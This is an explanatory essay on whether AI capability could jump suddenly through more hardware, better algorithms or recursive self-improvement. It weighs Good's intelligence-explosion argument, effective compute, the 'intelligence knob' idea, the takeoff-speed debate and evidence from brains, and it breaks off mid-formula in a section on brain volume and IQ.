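# Hardware, algorithms or self-modification: what could make AI capability jump quickly

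## In what ways can an AI system become more capable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much more capable at tasks such as writing, programming, translation and mathematical reasoning since the early 2010s, partly because developers trained them on far more hardware and partly because training methods and data improved. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which has renewed interest in the old idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so effectively that progress becomes very fast and keeps accelerating. Whether this could happen, and how suddenly, depends on where the improvement would come from.

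### How developers build and run a model

Most leading AI systems are built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function arranged in layers of simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the network produces from a given input. The weights are learned in training rather than written by hand. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

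Developers choose the network's design, and most now use the transformer. Its attention mechanism gives more influence to the parts of an input that matter most, such as the words that settle the meaning of a sentence. Developers also choose the number of layers and the training settings. These choices are called hyperparameters, unlike the weights, which training adjusts. For example, the learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights, and the batch size sets how many examples go into each correction.

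A hyperparameter can substantially affect how much computation training takes while hardly affecting the end result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of image-recognition networks and at first lowered the learning rate in abrupt steps. When they lowered it smoothly instead, the networks often needed only a quarter to half as much computation to reach a fixed, modest level of accuracy, but their final accuracy barely changed.

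Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write, divides the development of a general-purpose system into stages that need very different amounts of compute. Collecting and cleaning the data takes mostly human labour. Pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result with a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. Developers train the model further on selected examples, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs (such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem) and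 penalises bad ones. Finally, they add scaffolding, which is ordinary software that gives the model a memory, a web browser or other tools.

Using a model also takes compute, called inference compute. It has become more important with reasoning systems, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Until recently, most capability gains came from larger models, more data and more compute in pre-training. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute.

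Developers also run many trials before releasing a model, and the trials cost more than training the model itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the training runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. These figures measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a large training run does, so the split in actual computation may be less lopsided. Running models for users cost OpenAI a further $1.8 billion in 2024, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

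### Hardware, software and self-modification

The simplest way to make an AI system more capable is to add hardware. A developer can buy more chips, buy faster ones or run the same ones for longer, and can use the extra compute to do a larger training run or to give the system more time to reason when it is in use. AI could itself help by designing better chips or better ways to make them.

Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, and researchers measure it by the training compute it saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this saving precisely as the compute-equivalent gain. If an old training method A reaches a certain performance with compute C, and a new method A′ matches it with compute C/f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute. "Algorithm" here includes the network architecture, the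 rule for updating the weights, the learning-rate schedule and the balance between model size and the amount of data, so a better hyperparameter counts as software progress if it saves compute.

Better data also saves compute. Epoch AI argues in its newsletter that most software progress might come from data, which would make the usual term, "algorithmic progress", somewhat misleading. The term "algorithmic improvement" is best kept for the part that comes from algorithms and designs.

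Hardware and software gains combine in a single quantity:

**effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software since a reference date**

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes growth in effective compute as the growth in raw computation that would have produced the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains the next one on five times the hardware for just as long, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meanwhile, its researchers have found methods that reach any given capability with a third of the compute. Effective compute has then risen by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15, so the old methods would have needed 15 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce an equally good model. Because the gains multiply, a modest advance in software adds more effective compute when the developer is also adding chips.

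The same calculation works on historical figures. Hernandez and Brown cite a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, and estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold over the same period. Software contributed the remaining factor of 25.

The gain f(C) can vary with C, so a method that saves two thirds of the compute in a small experiment may save more or less in a large run. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run are called scale-dependent innovations. Effective compute is also an input rather than a measure of capability, so fifteen times as much of it does not make a model fifteen times as capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that even unlimited effective compute would leave current kinds of model weak at tasks whose output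 cannot be scored cleanly.

Self-modification increases an AI's capability through better hardware or software, so it is not a separate third route. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term both to an AI that edits its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system, and it lists the forms that the feedback could take. On the hardware side, AI could develop better chip designs or tools for making faster chips. On the software side, it could make pre-training cheaper or more productive, fine-tune its own weights, or rewrite its own scaffolding.

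Self-modification changes who does the work and what resources it takes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how far the company, which develops the Claude models, has handed its own research over to AI. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its successor, and adds the condition "given enough compute". Anthropic reports that writing code and running an experiment now take almost no human time but still need compute. The AI uses inference compute to do the work, and the experiments use additional compute.

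Direct access to its own files would not spare an AI much of this expense. A large model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, and researchers still understand poorly how models work internally. An AI with permission to rewrite its weights would usually have to find better ones as its developers do, by training, and then test whether they were better.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, suggests that improvements in software can still depend on more hardware. It improved on the earlier GPT-4.5 with less compute in its final training run, but Epoch AI considers it likely that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total once experiments are included. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025.

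### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic case for an intelligence explosion long before any of these methods were in use. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in a few sentences, which come apart into these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
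2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines still.
4. Each better machine could do the same in its turn.
5. An intelligence explosion follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good did not state the fourth step, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds it implicit in his reasoning. The definition and the remark about design are hard to dispute. The third step is a little less secure than it looks, because a machine that is better than people at design might still be unable to design something better than itself. Still, the argument assumes that people have built a machine cleverer than themselves, and it would be odd if a much better designer could not improve on their work.

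The choice of route affects the fourth step, turning a design into a working machine. If the next machine needs a new kind of chip, somebody has to build the factory equipment, make the chips and install them before the process can repeat. If it needs only a new training run, the existing chips will do, but the run will occupy them for weeks or months. The time each loop takes is called the generation time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples ranging from seconds for a redesigned scaffold, through months for better pre-training, to decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips. The quickest loops also change the smallest part of what makes a system good at AI research, and a fixed model that kept rewriting its scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements.

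The argument establishes that the process could begin once the first ultraintelligent machine exists. It does not establish how long each round would take, how much each would add, or whether the gains would shrink until the process stopped. Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" but declined to guess on what principles its successors would work.

### What an IQ score measures

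Good's argument treats intelligence as a quantity that a machine can keep gaining. IQ, the number most people associate with intelligence, is a rank within a human population rather than a measure of such a quantity. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people and convert the raw results so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 15. A score of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean and higher than the scores of about 84% of people. A score of 130 is higher than about 98%, and roughly one person in 740 reaches 145.

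The IQ scale has no zero point, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. Scores are also based on a normal curve, on which about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and the world's population is only about a ninth of that. Saying that an AI has an IQ of 200 or 1,000 therefore ranks it where there is nobody to compare it with.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, it would remain unclear what numbers to attach to the ranks. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of chess players. But every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Whether AI progress counts as steady or explosive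 can depend on which measure is chosen, which is one reason researchers often fall back on effective compute.

### Speed and visibility

The route also affects how much warning the rest of the world would have. Chips, data centres and power supplies take months or years to put in place, and outsiders can count them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of it at the end of 2025. It also keeps a public dataset of who uses AI chips, and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It is harder to see what a company does with its chips. Denain and Wu could make their estimates for Z.ai and MiniMax only because both companies had to publish their spending when they went public.

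Software changes are much harder for outsiders to detect than hardware changes. A better training method or mix of data can run on chips a company already has, and the company has commercial reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders know little about how developers build the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they know least about systems that companies use only internally, which are the ones that would be doing the AI research. A new pre-training method still takes weeks or months of computation, but improvements to post-training or scaffolding can reach an existing model sooner, and outsiders may not learn of them until the company releases the result.

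## Could changing one number make an AI far more intelligent?

The fastest imaginable improvement to an AI would need no new chips or training run. Suppose an AI about as capable as a good human researcher is allowed to read and edit its own program. It finds a line that sets its intelligence to 100, changes the number to 1,000 and restarts. The restarted system is far more intelligent than any person, so it soon finds something else to increase.

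Some sceptics have criticised a similar idea. In his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang complained that some believers in an intelligence explosion imply that brains and AI programs have hidden "intelligence knobs" that we need only be clever enough to find. A writer for Mind Matters (2018), paraphrasing the Google researcher François Chollet, wrote that intelligence is "not a knob we twist". People who take an explosion seriously usually make a milder claim. In 2023 Scott Alexander reviewed a model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The model ranks every AI, present and future, on a single scale, the effective compute needed to train it. Alexander also described a "fast takeoff" in which one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. Neither the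 scale nor the insight is a number that an AI could change in its own code.

Written out as an argument, the thought experiment needs five premises:

1. One quantity controls an AI's general ability.
2. Somebody can raise that quantity without a matching rise in compute or data, and without retraining the system.
3. The AI or its makers can find it.
4. Raising it brings a large gain.
5. The gain makes the next such change easier.

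A single jump needs only the first four. An explosion needs the last one as well.

### A score is not a setting

IQ is a poor choice for the quantity in the story. A person's IQ is a test result, and no part of the brain stores it. Changing the score would not make the person more intelligent, just as painting a higher number on a thermometer does not warm the room. The target of 1,000 is also meaningless, because IQ only ranks people against one another.

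Writers on the subject still use IQ loosely. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagined an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about it, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. He was explaining a view held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could take off very suddenly. On this view, progress can be perfectly steady on the right measure and still take everyone by surprise. The point is good, but IQ is a rank, so it can't triple as the illustration requires.

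Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, admitted that no precise and objective measure of general intelligence extends far beyond the human range. He instead used a rough unit, in which 1H is the human level and a system at 1,000H makes discoveries and inventions a thousand times as fast as people do. Rates of discovery can be multiplied, but a system can score well on this scale without being especially clever, because a hundred ordinary researchers would together score about 100H.

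A more exact proposal comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)**

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. This number applies to people, animals and machines alike. It can never exceed 1, however, so an agent that scored 0.6 could not become ten times as intelligent. Nobody can calculate it exactly either, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* discusses this definition and adds a more ordinary worry, that any single number oversimplifies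 what a mind can do.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) pointed out that the wider case for an intelligence explosion also assumes one coherent concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence do not insist that intelligence is a single quantity. The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a page headed *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, and the answer begins with "No".

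### The settings that developers can change

Some of the numbers that developers set for a neural network strongly affect its ability. Its size is probably the closest to an intelligence dial, and it depends on the network's width (the number of units in each layer) and depth (the number of layers). Larger networks trained on more data have generally been more capable. In a standard transformer, the number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the depth and the square of the width. Doubling the width therefore gives about four times as many weights, and processing each word takes about four times as much computation. If the developer also quadruples the training data, as scaling up usually requires, the training run takes about sixteen times as much computation.

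An AI could not make itself more intelligent just by increasing its own width and restarting, because the new units would have no learned weights. Engineers can add units without changing the network's output, but the larger network improves only with further training.

The learning rate is cheaper to change, but it has no effect on a finished model, because it acts only during training. There it matters a lot, since a network may learn nothing useful if the rate is far too high. Developers have already tuned it, though, and that leaves little to win. If η is the learning rate and η* is the best value, then close to η* the final error behaves roughly like this:

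**error(η) ≈ error(η\*) + c · (η − η\*)²**

Here c is a positive constant. Halving the distance to the best value removes three quarters of the excess error, and at the best value no small change helps. The same is true of most carefully tuned settings. The smoother learning-rate schedule that Hernandez and Brown tried fits this pattern, since it saved a lot of compute but barely changed the final accuracy.

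Sampling temperature is a setting that anyone can change at no cost. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

**probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ / T)**

In this formula, zᵢ is the word's score and T is the temperature. If three candidate words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model picks the highest-scoring word 67% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. A lower temperature makes the output more predictable and a higher one makes it more varied, and a bad choice of temperature can spoil the result. But temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so if the model has scored a wrong word highest, no temperature will make the right one most likely.

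Reasoning effort fits the thought experiment best. Many recent models have a setting, often with levels such as low, medium and high, that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. A user can raise it in a moment, and answers to hard questions often improve even though the weights stay the same. But the higher setting uses more inference compute for every question. A model that writes 20,000 words of intermediate steps instead of 1,000 needs roughly twenty times as much computation per answer.

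The gains can also be modest for the money spent. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on visual puzzles that most people find easy, tried an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model scored 75.7% in its cheaper configuration and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, which it used to make many more attempts at each puzzle. The extra compute cut the share of failures by about half and required no retraining, unlike a change to the model's width or depth, but it raised the cost of each puzzle more than a hundredfold.

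In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the blogger cowtrix answered Chiang that an intelligence knob does exist and that it is compute. On this view, developers can turn it without understanding the resulting networks. This account of how AI has improved is hard to fault, but it gives up the most striking part of the thought experiment, since each turn of the knob now requires money, chips and time. A commenter on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten had a related doubt about AI improving itself by writing better code, because most of the gains seemed to have come from compute and data. Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018 partly support this doubt, since hardware contributed far more than better algorithms did.

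### Why nobody has found the number yet

In his long debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to doubt that developers have missed some other simple setting with a large effect. As Alexander reports the argument, AI companies care greatly about how capable their products are, so if a trivial change could make a product ten times better, they would make it. Large, easy gains remain only where nobody has looked for them. Alexander gives the analogy of a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight, but few firms neglect profit this way. Christiano thinks evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that set humans apart from chimpanzees, which left easy gains available, whereas AI companies are already trying to make their products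 more capable.

Yudkowsky expects the decisive advance in AI to be a missing idea. He compares it to the work of the Wright brothers, who he argues built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than giving a failed one four times the wingspan. So the most prominent advocate of a sudden takeoff would probably agree with the sceptics that increasing an existing number is the wrong way to picture a sudden jump. The two sides disagree about how likely it is that a missing idea exists, and about whether weaker versions of it would appear first.

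It is also unclear how much an AI would need to understand about itself to find the change. Loosemore's one absolute requirement for an explosion is an AI clever enough to understand its own design. He adds that a machine able to do general household work might fall short of this, as many people would. Chiang thinks such understanding is a long way off even for much simpler systems. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302, and biologists still cannot fully explain the worm's behaviour despite having mapped every connection between them.

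Chiang's worm example points to a less serious obstacle than he suggests. Developers found good network designs by trying many and keeping the ones that worked, without working out what each weight does, and an AI could do the same. However, testing a new width or learning rate means training a network, which takes compute. An AI might choose what to try more quickly than its developers, but it would still have to wait for the results.

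### How much a faster or cleverer mind could do

Estimates differ enormously on what the AI would achieve if the search succeeded and it could suddenly think much faster. Chiang imagines a program equal to an average human programmer, running a hundred times as fast for a year. If it wrote a thousand lines of code a day, it would produce about 36 million lines in its hundred years of work, somewhat fewer than the 45 million that the operating system Windows XP supposedly had. He calls this impressive but says the program would still be a long way from creating an AI cleverer than itself, because that would take a research breakthrough, which an average programmer might never make even with unlimited time.

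Loosemore starts with a better mind, an artificial scientist. At 1,000H, with the whole factor coming from speed, it could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. That is slightly optimistic, because a day at that speed is equivalent to less than three years of human thought, and Einstein took almost nine years between leaving school and publishing the special theory. At his pace, the artificial scientist would need about three days, which is still very fast. The two authors disagree less about speed than about which kind of mind is being sped up. More time helps a mind that can already do the task, but may do very little for one that can't.

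A rise in the quality of thinking could have larger effects. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, gives the example of a weaker programmer who plans twice as many steps as a project needs and takes twice as long over each one, so the project takes four times as long. More levels of planning would multiply the delay further. A small difference in skill can therefore make a large difference in results, especially on complicated and unfamiliar problems, which are common in AI research.

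But AI research also involves a lot of routine work and waiting for experiments to finish. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as human researchers. Three times is more likely if progress depends on a long series of small results, each needed to plan the next experiment. A thousand times would make sense if human researchers keep missing breakthroughs that their existing data already support.

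Chiang also objects that discoveries rarely come from one mind working alone. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953 and stayed active for decades, but other people invented DNA sequencing and the other major techniques that followed. Running copies of the two men at a hundred times normal speed would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did. This objection is weaker against AI in general than against a single machine with one raised setting, because a developer can run many copies at once and let them share their work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a similar point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing that it matters little whether we picture a computing system as one agent or a hundred, provided that it behaves coherently.

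### Whether one gain leads to the next

Chiang describes the chain of improvements as a ladder. A person with an IQ of 300 works out how to raise someone's IQ to 350, the person at 350 works out how to reach 400, and so on. He gives two reasons to doubt that this would happen. First, people with IQs of 130 or 160 have never raised anyone's from 70 to 100, which should be easier. Second, a person with an IQ of 300 might be able to raise others only to 200, which would be a wonderful achievement but would end the process.

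The first of these reasons does not apply well to machines. Nobody can copy a brain, change one thing and compare the two versions, but AI developers do this with networks all the time. Alexander observes that researchers with ordinary human intelligence have also made AI systems far more capable over several decades without becoming any cleverer themselves. In his version of the ladder, Elon Musk replaces his brain with an exactly equivalent computer that he can edit. Suppose Musk needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The next change might take him longer, because he has already used the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer. An intelligence explosion requires the second effect to keep outweighing the first.

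A little arithmetic makes the condition exact. Suppose that each gain is k times as large as the one before. When k is less than 1, all the gains together come to

**total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − k)**

The total is twice the first gain if k is 0.5, a thousand times the first gain if k is 0.999, and unlimited if k is 1 or more. Yudkowsky had such a threshold in mind when he compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. Alexander found the comparison confusing, because an AI keeps the intelligence it gains, while neutrons disappear. The sum partly supports him, since a thousand times the first gain might be more than enough to surpass people even though k is below the threshold.

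However, with k at 0.999, an AI needs about 3,000 rounds to reach 95% of the total. That would take 250 years if each round needs a month of training, or 50 minutes if each takes a second. The thought experiment seems alarming because changing a number in a file is instant. But of the settings that raise ability, only reasoning effort works that quickly, and it soon reaches its maximum.

A computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considered a less favourable case, in which exponential increases in a machine's intelligence bring only linear improvements in its skill at designing other machines. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence after a time T grows roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. For example, suppose a machine starts at 2 on some scale and in each round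 adds the base-2 logarithm of its current level. After ten rounds it reaches about 34, while a machine that doubled in every round would reach 2,048. Both machines gain more in each round than in the last, but only the doubling machine's growth could be called an explosion.

Some improvements work only once. Chiang gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. A programmer writes a better compiler and translates it with the old one. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, so the programmer uses it to translate its own code, which makes it fast too. Repeating this step produces an identical copy. Chiang admits that compilers are very different from AI, but the example shows how a program can improve itself and then stop, because translating the same code again adds no new way to make programs faster.

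### If the cause of the gain does not matter

Someone who asks what would happen if an AI raised its intelligence tenfold may be deliberately leaving out how it did so, as a physics problem might leave out friction. The gain could come from a discovery in mathematics, a new training method or a very large purchase of chips. If so, the thought experiment doesn't depend on networks having an IQ setting. It depends on the claim that a large gain would make further gains easier, which could be true however the first one came about.

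If Anyone Builds It argues roughly that animal intelligence is not a single quantity, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. It argues that limits and complications might slow an AI down, but there is no reason to expect them to stop it close to the human level. This is a fair reply to the objection that AI can't far surpass humans because intelligence has many parts, but it gives little indication of how quickly a gap would open.

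The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made a version of the argument that does not depend on a single number. He called a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Programming and machine learning seem more likely to be extendible. If people build the first human-level AI by an extendible method, they can improve the method to build a more intelligent system, and that system can improve the method again.

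The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected in 2012 that no extendible method exists if P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, and it includes many difficult scheduling and packing problems. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP are not in P, but no one has proved it. McDermott's version of an extendible method required each improved program to quickly solve every problem in one of the hardest groups within NP, up to a size that grew with each improvement.

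Defenders of the explosion argument replied that Chalmers never required perfect solutions, only that programs improve until they greatly outperform people, who don't solve such problems perfectly either. A delivery company, for example, would be satisfied with a route 2% longer than the best possible one. The reply seems right. P ≠ NP may mean that no machine will ever be perfect at these tasks, but it gives no reason to think that people are already close to the best a machine could do.

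The word "easily" in Chalmers's definition is harder to defend. Current training methods are extendible in his sense, and developers have extended them for years, but mostly by paying for more compute. A jump as sudden as the one in the thought experiment would probably need a new technique that got far more out of existing hardware. In the report that Alexander reviewed, Davidson granted that a comparison with human evolution gave this possibility some support. He judged such evidence two or three times as likely if sudden leaps occur as if they don't, which would raise a 5% estimate of the chance of such a leap only to between 10% and 14%. Alexander suspected that Davidson was still thinking too much in terms of compute, because a new approach might need less of it from the start, and someone clever enough might think of one today.

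## Do brains show that small changes can bring large gains in intelligence?

People who expect a sudden leap in AI often appeal to biology, because brains are the only other systems known to produce general intelligence. Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, although their brains are only a few times as large. Albert Einstein had a brain of ordinary size but made discoveries that other physicists had missed. A human brain also runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single AI chip uses. In each case, ability seems to differ much more than hardware does, as it would have to in a sudden jump in AI.

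### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain is about 1,350 cubic centimetres in volume, and a chimpanzee brain is about 400. By common estimates, a chimpanzee brain has about 28 billion neurons, a third of the human total of 86 billion. This threefold difference is tiny compared with the growth of AI training runs since 2012.

Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that most of the gap comes from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, rather than from brain size. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly under strong pressure. If a brain four times as large (he rounds the difference up) had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor of ours, into a modern human, the change would probably have taken much less than five million years. His more cautious conclusion, which is harder to dispute, is that the fossil record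 counts against any theory in which every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, because our ancestors did not need a hundred times as much brain to become human.

Yudkowsky's second argument is about energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which is a heavy burden for an animal that may go hungry. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour the energy saving and the brain would shrink. But our ancestors' brains grew as their algorithms improved, so each improvement must have made extra neurons more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox: when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each new improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last, as might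 have happened if returns had been falling steeply.

Neither argument shows how much an animal would gain from a larger brain with the same algorithms, and Yudkowsky admits that we can learn very little about this from the evidence. Difficult births may have stopped heads from growing further, although Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. The change in algorithms was not necessarily small either. It took a couple of hundred thousand generations and could have consisted of thousands of separate genetic changes.

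A common reply is that culture, not individual intelligence, explains most of the gap. No single human could build a rocket from scratch. People managed it because there are billions of them, and because speech and writing let each generation start from what the last one knew. Yudkowsky accepts that the more of our success we attribute to writing and large populations, the less we can attribute to better brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a one-time threshold, a cleverer AI could not repeat the gain humans got from crossing it.

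The AI researcher Quintin Pope used this point in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* to argue that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. Evolution adjusts the genes that set up a brain. Each brain then learns from scratch, taking billions of small steps for every step evolution takes, and almost all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Progress was bound to speed up sharply once each generation could build on what the previous one had learned. AI developers do not train their systems this way, and a language model gets much of humanity's accumulated knowledge in its first training run.

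Yudkowsky responds to the argument from culture by saying that culture and intelligence depend on each other. If chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He also argues that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass it on slowly and badly, while a thousand copies of an AI might be able to exchange complete skills. However, he grants that going from no shared knowledge to a little might be worth more than going from a little to nearly all of it. The argument from culture therefore weakens the case for a jump in the intelligence of a single mind, but AIs that learned to share what they know could still gain a lot.

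Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that set humans apart. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes his argument that evolution favoured whatever helped individual chimpanzees survive and reproduce, which overlapped only slightly with skill at technology, science or passing on culture. Christiano would therefore not be surprised if simple changes to a chimpanzee made it much better at these things. When a process starts to select for an ability it had neglected, that ability can improve very quickly. AI developers continually select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

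Ngo is only partly convinced. He asks why no other animal has developed an advanced culture, and gives a 45% chance that the main reason is the one Christiano's argument needs, that evolution was not directly selecting for it. He gives a 40% chance that culture is of little use to an animal until its other mental skills are good enough. Experiments on how people copy skills suggest why usefulness might rise abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the number of learners it reaches before somebody gets it wrong is, on average, about

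**length of chain = 1 ÷ (1 − p)**

If each learner in a chain copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for about 10 learners. At 95% it lasts for about 20, and at 99% for about 100. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group retains. Small improvements might also bring large gains in AI if one skill becomes valuable only when others are nearly perfect, even if developers were aiming for usefulness all along.

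Ngo also doubts that developers will spot every simple improvement. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a comment on his post, takes it as obvious that simple changes to chimpanzees existed, since humans evolved, and treats the real question as whether developers will spot such improvements in AI. As a precedent, much of the AI field dismissed neural networks, the approach that now dominates it, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple neural networks. Ngo adds that a long delay in finding an idea could make the eventual jump larger, because by then there may be far more compute to apply it to.

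Christiano's reply is strongest when developers can measure what they want, because they will notice and pursue any improvement. But they may neglect an ability whose usefulness is hard to measure, much as evolution did. The chimpanzee comparison therefore makes it credible that a better design could bring a very large gain with only a few times as much hardware. It doesn't show how long finding that design would take or how many experiments it would need.

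### Einstein and other physicists

The differences between people are smaller than those between species, and they arise without millions of years of evolution. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from the example of Einstein. In 1905, while working full time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in separate packets, explained the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, published the special theory of relativity and derived E = mc². But his brain had not received three times the "training compute" of a physics professor's. The post infers that small differences in the brain's settings, which it compares to hyperparameters, can greatly change what a mind achieves. On this view, an AI might improve suddenly near genius level even if it never worked on improving itself.

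The post suggests that moving from 5.4 to 6.4 standard deviations above the human average is a smaller change than doubling training compute. But standard deviations, like IQ scores, only rank people. That move is the step from one person in 30 million to one in 13 billion, and it doesn't show how much their brains differ. The word "hyperparameters" may also mislead. Geneticists have linked differences in intelligence to many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, so a genius probably benefits from thousands of small advantages rather than one unusual setting.

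Research on brain size supports part of the argument. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 independent samples totalling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Earlier results had varied widely, starting with 0.51 in the first study to use brain scans, so the team tried many defensible ways of choosing and analysing the data. The resulting estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

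Large single samples give similar figures. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, studied 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had had a brain scan and taken at least one mental test. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* puts the correlation in that sample at 0.276. Another large study, which *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites, found a correlation of 0.19 for problem-solving that does not depend on prior knowledge.

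The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that one quantity accounts for in the other, so a correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. It also gives a rough prediction:

**expected IQ = 100 + 15 × 0.24 × z**

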